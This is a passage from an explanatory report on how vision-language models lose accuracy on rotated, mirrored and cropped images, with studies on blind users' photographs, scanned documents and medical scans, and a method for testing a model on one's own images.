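For documents, software can instead work out the orientation from the page itself. One kind of detector tries to read some of the text in all four orientations and keeps the one in which it recognises the characters most confidently. Another is a small image classifier that picks one of the four orientations. A page of drawings gives both kinds few clues to its orientation, and neither can correct a mirrored page because they consider only rotations.

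A detector can also turn an upright image the wrong way. Let a be the model's accuracy on upright images and b its accuracy on turned ones, t the share of images that arrive turned, and e the share that are turned after correction. Then

accuracy without correction = a − t(a − b)

accuracy with correction = a − e(a − b)

so correction helps only if e is smaller than t. On OCRBench, a text-recognition benchmark, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, report that GPT-4o scored 83.1 per cent on the original images and 46.6 per cent after a half turn. Suppose 2 per cent of an office's scans are upside down. Without correction GPT-4o would score 82.4 per cent. With a detector that leaves 5 per cent of the pages upside down, including some that were upright before, it would score 81.3 per cent. A detector with 95 per cent accuracy sounds good, but here it does more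 harm than good.

The best measured result comes from Shin and colleagues, whose separate orientation program brought GPT-5.1 back to within half a percentage point of its original accuracy. They had turned every picture in that test, so t was at its maximum, and the result is weak evidence for how the program would perform on a collection in which almost everything is upright. In *RotBench*, GPT-4o still misjudged 12 to 20 per cent of photographs after voting, though the set was unusually difficult. A vote with that error rate would prevent more errors than it caused only if at least a similar share of the photographs arrived turned.

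A sensible compromise is to rotate an image only when the orientation detector is very confident. This leaves some sideways or upside-down images uncorrected but protects most upright ones from being rotated by mistake. The software should also keep the original, because users sometimes ask about the orientation itself.

### Training on pairs of pictures

Training can reduce errors without increasing the computation needed for each answer. The simplest approach is to add rotated or mirrored copies to the training data with the same answers as the originals. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, argue that this isn't enough, because training never rewards the model for answering both versions correctly. Their alternative, ConsistRoll, modifies a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, a program compares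 each with the known answer, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

ConsistRoll works as follows:

1. A filter removes questions containing words such as "left", "top" or "clockwise" from the paired training. About 7,000 of 8,082 questions remain. The others receive ordinary GRPO training.
2. The model writes two answers for the original picture and two for a rotated copy.
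3. Each correct answer earns 1 point. If an answer for the original and its partner for the copy are both correct and agree, each earns a bonus of 0.5.
4. The program compares all four scores with their common average.

The common average matters when the model answers correctly for every original and wrongly for every copy. The scores within each pair are then identical, so the model could learn nothing from comparing them, but in a group of four the correct answers score above the average.

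The bonus also directs effort towards the weaker version. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a correct answer for the original and the copy, the expected reward is

(p₀ + p₁)/2 + 0.5 × p₀ × p₁

Suppose p₀ is 0.9 and p₁ is 0.5. Raising p₁ by 0.1 adds 0.095 to the reward, while raising p₀ by the same amount adds 0.075. Without the bonus, each would add 0.05. Two matching wrong answers add nothing to the reward, so the model can't increase it by being consistently wrong.

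Zou and colleagues tested the result on 754 geometry problems, each with its original diagram and a rotated copy.

| Model | Training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right both times or wrong both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None added | 78 | 57 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 65 | 55 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ConsistRoll | 43 | 51 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None added | 58 | 46 | 86.4 |
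| Qwen3-VL-4B | GRPO | 48 | 43 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | ConsistRoll | 22 | 35 | 91.9 |

(The percentages for Qwen3-VL-4B differ from what the counts imply by up to 0.6 points.)

The last column counts two different wrong answers as consistent, so answers may change more often than the table suggests. Ordinary GRPO accounts for roughly a third of the improvement in each model, so the paired training adds about 3.5 points. The most useful change is the drop in answers that rotation made wrong, by almost half in the smaller model and by more than half in the larger one.

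On wider benchmarks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showing the model rotated copies without the bonus raised the overall average from 54.9 to 55.4, while the full method, ConsistRoll, raised it to 57.5. This supports the argument that extra copies alone do little. But much of the gain came from general questions about pictures, where GRPO had lowered the average from 71.8 to 67.8. ConsistRoll brought it to 72.3, so it mainly prevented the damage done by GRPO. Bonuses slightly smaller and slightly larger than the chosen 0.5 gave overall averages of only 56.4 and 56.1, which suggests that some of that setting's advantage is luck.

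Geometry is a favourable case for the method, because rotating a triangle doesn't change its angles and most of the training questions were of the same kind as the test questions. The method also needs access to the model's weights and questions whose answers a program can check. The filter uses only the question's text, as Claude did when it sorted the NaturalBench questions, so training could reward a model for reading a rotated 6 as a 6 even when that is the wrong answer.

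ConsistRoll's results cover rotation and noise but not mirroring, which is riskier. If a developer mirrors half the training photographs without changing the captions, about half the photographs captioned "cup on the left" will show the cup on the right. A model trained on them can do no better than treat "left" and "right" as interchangeable. Swapping the two words in the mirrored photographs' captions fixes the simplest cases, but not backward lettering or reversed clock faces.

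A different approach is to train a model to undo flips, so that it learns to notice them rather than ignore them. This also requires knowing which picture was the original. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) gives a training example in which the supposedly damaged picture shows a website with readable text and the "restored" one shows the text backwards. Either the source image was already mirrored or the two descriptions were swapped. A model trained on many such examples would learn to flip pictures that were already correct.

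### Models that edit the image while reasoning

Some generative models can alter an image partway through an answer. The model writes a command or a short program, and separate software runs it and returns the resulting image to the model as a new input. In an example from *PyVision* (2025), the model is asked to read an upside-down image and writes code that rotates it 180 degrees. In another, it crops the image to an advertising board to find out what kind of shop the board belongs to. Guo and colleagues credit OpenAI's o3 with popularizing this approach in 2025.

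Editing has an advantage over a separate orientation detector because the model can check the result and try again. In an example from Guo and colleagues, their model CodeVision flips an image by mistake, detects that the result is still wrong and then rotates it by 90 degrees. They trained three Qwen models in two stages to build CodeVision. The first stage used about 5,000 worked examples written by GPT-5. The second used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 questions, each labelled with the edit it required, and rewarded the right edit as well as the right answer.

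The table shows accuracy on OCRBench, in per cent. CodeVision-7B started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and CodeVision-32B as Qwen3-VL-32B. Thyme is another model with image-editing tools.

| Model | Original | Vertical flip | Horizontal flip | 180° | 90° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 12.9 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 61.9 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 41.3 | 39.4 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 71.5 |
| Thyme | 86.3 | 13.3 | 27.2 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
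| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4 | 17.0 | 32.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| CodeVision-7B | 87.2 | 67.4 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.6 | 13.8 | 35.1 | 64.3 | 67.8 | 66.4 |
| CodeVision-32B | 87.8 | 68.3 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 82.8 | 81.1 |

CodeVision-7B averaged 70.6 per cent across the five alterations, compared with 49.9 for the model it was built from. (The paper gives a gain of 17.4 points because its averages include the original images.) The improvement was very uneven, at 50 points on vertical flips but only 2 on images turned by 90 degrees, where CodeVision-7B still scored 15 points below its result on the originals. This fits *RotBench*'s evidence that Qwen2.5-VL-7B has great difficulty telling a clockwise quarter turn from an anticlockwise one, even after training. The larger CodeVision model recovered about three quarters of the points lost at 90 degrees.

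The smaller model had more trouble reading charts. On ChartQAPro, a set of reasoning questions about charts, CodeVision-7B scored 39.1 per cent on the original images and between 29.0 and 31.4 per cent on the altered ones. CodeVision-32B scored 57.4 per cent on the originals and between 52.8 and 54.7 per cent on the altered images.

Giving a model an editing tool doesn't ensure that it will correct an altered image. Thyme has such a tool but scored 13.3 per cent on vertically flipped images, slightly worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B without tools. A model must first recognise that something is wrong with the image. Guo and colleagues applied one of five turns or flips to each of 200 images and asked models to identify which one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly, while people made no mistakes. Because of this weakness, the researchers gave GPT-5 information about the edit each image needed when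 it wrote the worked examples for CodeVision.

Many tests of tool use also give the model a hint. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the instructions for one set of tasks list a rotation tool and a flipping tool, which strongly suggests that the picture may be turned. *TIR-Bench* (2025) has three versions of its instructions. One adds nothing to the user's question, another suggests writing code to process the image, and the third tells the model to rotate the image by the angles in the answer options and check each one. Only the first tests whether a model will turn a picture without a hint.

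CodeVision seems to do this fairly often, but it was trained on the same five alterations used in the test. It could perform quite differently on a picture tilted by 20 degrees, or on a photographed page with one upside-down label.

Training a model to edit images can also teach it to edit too much. Early versions of CodeVision sometimes rotated upright images, or kept rotating an image after correcting it, because those actions had earned rewards. Guo and colleagues added penalties for unnecessary edits. With the penalties, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.7 per cent on V\*, the set of questions about small objects in large photographs. Without them, it scored 71.2 per cent, below the 74.6 per cent it had scored before any of this training. The model trained with penalties was also slightly more accurate than the original on unaltered OCRBench images, so harmful edits must be rare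 there.

Cropping can also cut out the answer. In one failure, CodeVision turned the picture correctly but cropped just beside the text it needed. Guo and colleagues also note that cropping tools often add only 2 to 5 per cent to accuracy, and that reinforcement learning without tools can match this. Each edit also requires the model to process another image and write more text before it answers. This extra processing is easier to justify for a page of mirrored writing, where the score rises from 17 to 67 per cent, than for an ordinary photograph that was already the right way up.

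## Relying on the models' visual judgements

In most experiments on cropping and turning, researchers start with a well-framed, upright picture and then alter it. In everyday use, the cropped or sideways picture may be the only one available. A blind person photographing a tin can't check that the label is in the frame, and a scanner copies a page upside down if someone feeds it in that way.

### Photographs by blind and low-vision people

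Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of CLIP on two collections of images taken by blind and low-vision people and two standard collections from the web. On average, CLIP was 15 percentage points less accurate on the blind and low-vision users' images. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst.

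Poor framing can explain only part of this, because the objects differed too. CLIP did about 25 points worse on objects that only blind people use, such as guide canes, than on everyday ones. Captions in three large training sets also mentioned objects that assist blind people 16 to 17 times less often than everyday objects. The researchers single out bad lighting and partly hidden objects among the problems with image quality. So the study is good evidence that CLIP served blind users worse, but it doesn't measure how much cropping or rotating an image affects accuracy.

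In *Shifted Reality*, Agarwal and Mowar altered blind users' photographs themselves, which makes the comparison cleaner, but they used very few images. They gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, 16 photographs in four orientations and 8 with and without a crop. It handled almost everything except upside-down pictures, where it mistook a toy Hulk for the Green Goblin. When they cropped the calorie count out of a picture of a juice bottle, GPT-4V still gave the right number, presumably because it had learned about the product in training. A blind user couldn't tell that the number hadn't come from the label, and the number would be wrong if the recipe had changed.

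The most useful measurements come from Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*. They had four models describe 1,859 photographs of packaged products taken by blind and low-vision people, and checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. They counted a description as correct only if it named the right product, brand and variety. They classed a photograph as turned if the product lay more than 45 degrees from its natural position. The table gives the percentage of correct descriptions.

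| Problem in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Turned | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Badly framed | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Badly framed and turned | 146 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| Badly framed, turned and blurred | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |

Each row contains different photographs, not altered copies of the same ones. The turned photographs may show harder products or smaller print, so the gaps between rows can't be attributed entirely to turning or framing. The row for turning alone also has few photographs, so GPT-4.1's 89.1 per cent is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Still, the researchers kept only photographs in which they could identify the product themselves, sometimes after searching for it online, so most of these errors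 can't be put down to missing evidence.

Garg and colleagues also report that turning images reduced the odds of a correct description (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by 79.5 per cent. A fall in odds that large can mean a much smaller fall in accuracy. In their statistical model, GPT-4.1's odds fall from about 38 to 1 to about 8 to 1, so its accuracy falls from 97 to 89 per cent.

Bad framing sometimes led the models to name the wrong brand. One photograph shows part of a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero, with "Zero" in view and "Sprite" mostly outside the frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper and the other three models called it Pepsi. The researchers had told the models to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged them to guess. All four models also failed to identify a blurred, sideways box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when half of the "M" was outside the frame. Three of the four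 identified it in a second photograph, taken with the camera moved just enough to include the whole letter.

These mistakes matter because many users rely on the model alone. In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people by the same researchers, about two thirds said they would mostly or always use AI alone to read a food label, and more than 45 per cent said the same of medicine labels. More than half rarely or never checked a description with a sighted person. One respondent's app had confused tinned pears with tinned peaches, to which the respondent's husband is severely allergic. Nobody knows whether the picture's framing caused that error.

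### Scanned documents

The best available guide to how much rotating a page can impair a model's reading comes from Guo and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o scored more than 36 points lower on OCRBench when the images were upside down. OCRBench mixes documents with signs and other kinds of text, so the loss on ordinary office scans could be larger or smaller.

The size at which a page reaches the model also matters, and it has changed a lot between model generations. Anthropic gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Under the resizing rules in Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, and OpenAI's equivalent, the page reaches the models at the following sizes.

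| Model, at its default setting | Size of the page in pixels |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 768 × 1,085 |
| Claude models before 4.7 | 924 × 1,307 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,075 × 1,520 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,075 × 1,520 |

If a user crops the page to its top half, GPT-5.1 no longer shrinks it, so the print becomes 40 per cent larger in the model's input. The same crop leaves the print the same size for GPT-6 Astra. Cropping may therefore have helped older models to read documents in a way that won't help newer ones, at least at this scanning resolution. At 300 dots per inch, the newer Claude models shrink an A4 page too, to about 1,620 by 2,300 pixels.

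Anthropic's software also adds blank rows and columns at the bottom and right until both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, the width of a patch. The 924 by 1,307 version gets 9 blank rows at the bottom. If the page is upside down, these rows are next to its original top edge. The patch borders then cut through the text 9 pixels away from where they did before, so for Claude a half turn can also act as a small shift.

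Gemini divides large images into tiles, and a small crop can change how many there are. Under a rough formula that Google gives developers, the same A4 page is divided into six tiles. Trimming 88 rows of pixels from the bottom, which might be only blank margin, reduces this to four and cuts visual tokens by a third. The formula may not describe the newest models well, because developers can set the maximum number of tokens per image from Gemini 3 onwards.

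OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their models don't receive an image's metadata, which includes the orientation tag. Neither company explains in its guide whether the software applies the tag before discarding it, so a photographed document may reach the model sideways or upside down. Users who want to be sure of the orientation can rotate the pixels themselves and save a new copy before uploading it.

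For difficult pages, OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends letting the model zoom, crop and rotate with code. Where that isn't possible, it suggests asking the model to locate a field, cropping to that field and asking again. In the worked example, the model looks for a number plate on a police form. The box it returns is only 0.7 per cent of the page's height, and the sample code adds a margin of 18 per cent of the box's size, which leaves little more than a thousandth of the page's height above and below the digits. A slight error in locating the field could therefore cut through them, and a wider margin would have little downside. OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for either method.

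### Medical images

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the medical model BiomedCLIP whether scans showed disease. They used 200 brain MRI images, 200 OCT scans of the retina and 200 chest X-rays, half of them from healthy people. On unaltered images, average accuracy was only 60 to 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. (Refusals to answer counted as errors, which explains part of the low score.)

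Mild alterations lowered average accuracy by about 2 points for MRI, 5 for OCT and 6 for X-rays. Noise lowered accuracy the most. The averages combine it with cropping, rotation, motion blur and uneven brightness, so they don't show the effect of cropping or rotation alone.

Mild cropping of the MRI images raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 65 to 74 per cent, probably because it removed the blank area around the head and made the brain larger in the image. Cheng and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for this gain, but that looks too low, because with 200 images each of the two accuracies is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

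The researchers also altered images strongly enough, in their view, to make a diagnosis unreliable, and counted how often the models flagged a problem with the image. On MRI images, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5 per cent of those with heavy noise but none of the strongly rotated ones. I doubt that failing to flag rotation is the same kind of failure as failing to flag heavy noise. Heavy noise destroys information, whereas a radiologist can turn a rotated scan back. A correct diagnosis that didn't mention the rotation would be acceptable, but a model that doesn't account for the rotation might give the wrong position for a tumour.

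Mirroring is more dangerous than rotation because it can move a finding to the wrong side without making the scan look odd. Radiologists conventionally view a chest X-ray as if they were facing the patient, so the patient's left lung appears on the right of the image. If software mirrors the image, a shadow in the left lung appears where the right lung should be. A radiologist can spot a mirrored chest X-ray because the heart, which normally points towards the patient's left, appears to point right, and the "L" or "R" marker is backwards. A mirrored brain scan can pass for a normal one because the two halves of the brain look much more alike than the two sides of the chest.

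A vertical flip can produce the same error in two steps. It turns a brain scan upside down, which someone may notice and correct by rotating the scan 180 degrees. But a vertical flip followed by that rotation is the same as a horizontal flip, so the scan is now upright but mirrored. Hospital file formats normally record which side is which, but this information can disappear when someone exports the scan as an ordinary picture.

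Cheng and colleagues didn't test mirroring, and their question wouldn't have revealed the problem it causes. Mirroring a scan moves a tumour to the wrong side, but "diseased" would still be the correct answer, so accuracy might not drop at all. To detect the error, a tester also has to ask which side the tumour is on and record how each scan was originally displayed.

### What the providers advise

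In a guide that covers GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns developers that its models may misread rotated or upside-down text and images. Anthropic warns of mistakes on rotated images, low-quality images and those under 200 pixels, in a guide whose examples use Claude Opus 5.5. Google tells developers to check that images are correctly rotated. All three companies therefore expect the user to correct an image's orientation before sending it.

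OpenAI recommends enlarging small text in images and using the most detailed setting where the model supports it. Anthropic says that images work best on its website when they are at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. It also advises against cropping out important context just to make text larger. This is sensible, because a crop of a price tag may be easy to read but not show which product the price belongs to. Both companies warn that their software may shrink large images, and Anthropic lets developers ask for an error message instead. That option is useful in a test, where the effect of unnoticed resizing could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of cropping.

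The warnings about medicine are stronger. OpenAI says its models are unsuitable for interpreting specialised scans such as CTs, and Anthropic says Claude isn't designed for complex diagnostic scans. Anthropic also tells users not to rely on Claude without human oversight for sensitive image analysis or for tasks that need perfect precision.

None of these warnings includes an error rate. They are also weak evidence about the newest models, because the lists of limitations cover many models and a company has little reason to delete a warning that may no longer be needed.

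### How far the figures apply to models in late 2026

Many of the measurements come from commercial models that their developers have since replaced. The table lists some that the main experiments covered.

| What the researchers tested | Commercial models | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts and crops of a few pixels | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| Reading mirrored and turned text | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Guo and colleagues |
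| Relations between objects after a quarter turn | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shin and colleagues |
| Recognising a picture's orientation | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 | *RotBench* |
| Adding enlarged tiles to a photograph | GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Vohra and Xu |
| Finding small objects | Gemini 3.8, Gemini 4 | Shi, Gan and Jiang |

Current evidence on object size and zooming is mixed. Gemini 4 can find much smaller objects than Gemini 3.8, but enlarged tiles still improved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers, so how a picture is framed still matters.

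The figures for small shifts, flips and turns are older, and I wouldn't apply them to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. GPT-4o's loss on upside-down text could be far smaller in a model that reads better, or in one that rotates the image with code before answering. Whether a developer has switched on such tools can matter as much as which model they use. But I wouldn't assume that the losses have disappeared either, because current models still divide images into patches, and a label can still change when two candidates are nearly tied.

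The broad pattern is more likely to last than the numbers. Labels for text, counts and small details should remain the most likely to change, and labels for large, familiar objects the least likely. Anyone who needs a rate for a current model will have to measure it.

### Testing a model on one's own images

A useful test needs no access to the model's internals. It works as follows:

1. Collect about 300 images of the kind the model will receive in use, each showing a different scene, object or document. Have a person record the right answer for each.
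2. Choose alterations that don't change the right answer, and make four altered versions of each image.
3. Send the original once to get a reference answer. Then send it four more times unaltered, and send each altered version once, always with the same question and settings.
4. Count how many images have at least one answer that differs from the reference, separately for the unaltered repeats and the altered versions.
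5. Compare every answer with the right one as well.

This takes 2,700 requests. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would cost about $14 in total, not counting the text. Paying someone to record the right answers would probably cost much more.

The choice of alterations depends on the question. Trimming 1 or 2 per cent from each side is safe for most photographs, unless something important touches the border. Mirroring is unsuitable for text, clock faces and anything that involves left and right. Half turns are worth including only if upside-down images occur in practice. Showing some of the altered images to a person who hasn't seen the originals helps to check that the answer stays the same.

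For written answers, the tester also has to decide what counts as a change. Garg and colleagues accepted spelling mistakes and synonyms such as "soda" and "soft drink", but not a wrong brand or "grilled chicken" for fried chicken. It is best to set these rules before looking at the results, and to apply them without knowing which answers came from altered images.

The unaltered repeats show how much the model's answers vary on their own. Suppose that 24 of the 300 images change at least once when altered and 9 change when merely repeated, with 4 images in both groups. Then 20 images change only when altered and 5 only when repeated. If the alterations had no effect, an image would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of getting 20 or more heads in 25 tosses is about 0.2 per cent, so the alterations almost certainly matter. (These numbers are invented.)

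If no image changes at all, the sample size limits how high the true rate could be. Let p be the share of images whose answer would change and n the number of independent images tested. The chance of seeing no changes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no answers change in 300 images, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of changed answers is below about 1 per cent (0.99 per cent). Dividing 3 by the number of images gives nearly the same limit when no answers change, and is easier to remember. A single changed answer in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and a test with one changed answer would need 473 images to bring the limit below 1 per cent. With 15 changed answers in 300, the best estimate of the rate is 5 per cent and the plausible range is roughly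 3 to 8 per cent.

The images have to be independent for this to work. Cropping 38 photographs in eight ways each gives 304 altered images, but label changes cluster on the same photographs, so the sample size is really 38. If none of the 38 photographs had a label change, the true rate could still be as high as 7.6 per cent. This limit applies only to the alterations tested and to images like those in the sample. Someone who wants a wrong label can search for a crop or rotation that produces one, so an average error rate understates the risk when images come from an adversary.

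A model that rarely changes its answers may still make many errors, so the test counts correctness separately. Suppose the 300 images divide as follows (again with invented numbers).

| | Reference answer right | Reference answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer never changed | 240 | 30 |
| Answer changed at least once | 12 | 18 |

The model is wrong on 48 images, or 16 per cent. If a person checks the 30 unstable images and judges them all correctly, 30 errors remain and the error rate falls to 10 per cent. The person corrects more than a third of the errors by checking a tenth of the images, because unstable answers are more likely to be wrong. But the remaining errors are all on images with stable answers, so a person should also check a random sample of those.

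Whether a 10 per cent error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake could do. It may be fine for sorting holiday photographs, but it is far too high for questions about a medicine label or an allergy. In those cases a person should check every answer, even if it stays the same when the image is cropped, mirrored or inverted.

Sending a picture to a person can compromise a blind user's privacy. More than half of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed said they would mostly or always choose AI alone when personal privacy mattered most. Because 63 per cent usually took two or three photographs to get the information they wanted, an app could compare the model's answers across these photographs with little extra effort from the user, and suggest human help only when the answers conflict.

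The test needs repeating whenever the model changes, even if its name stays the same. Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet while Cheng and colleagues were running their experiments, so they tested both versions. The older version flagged 82.5 per cent of brain scans with severe motion blur, and the newer one flagged 62.9 per cent. Some providers let developers request a dated version of a model, so a test result stays valid for longer.
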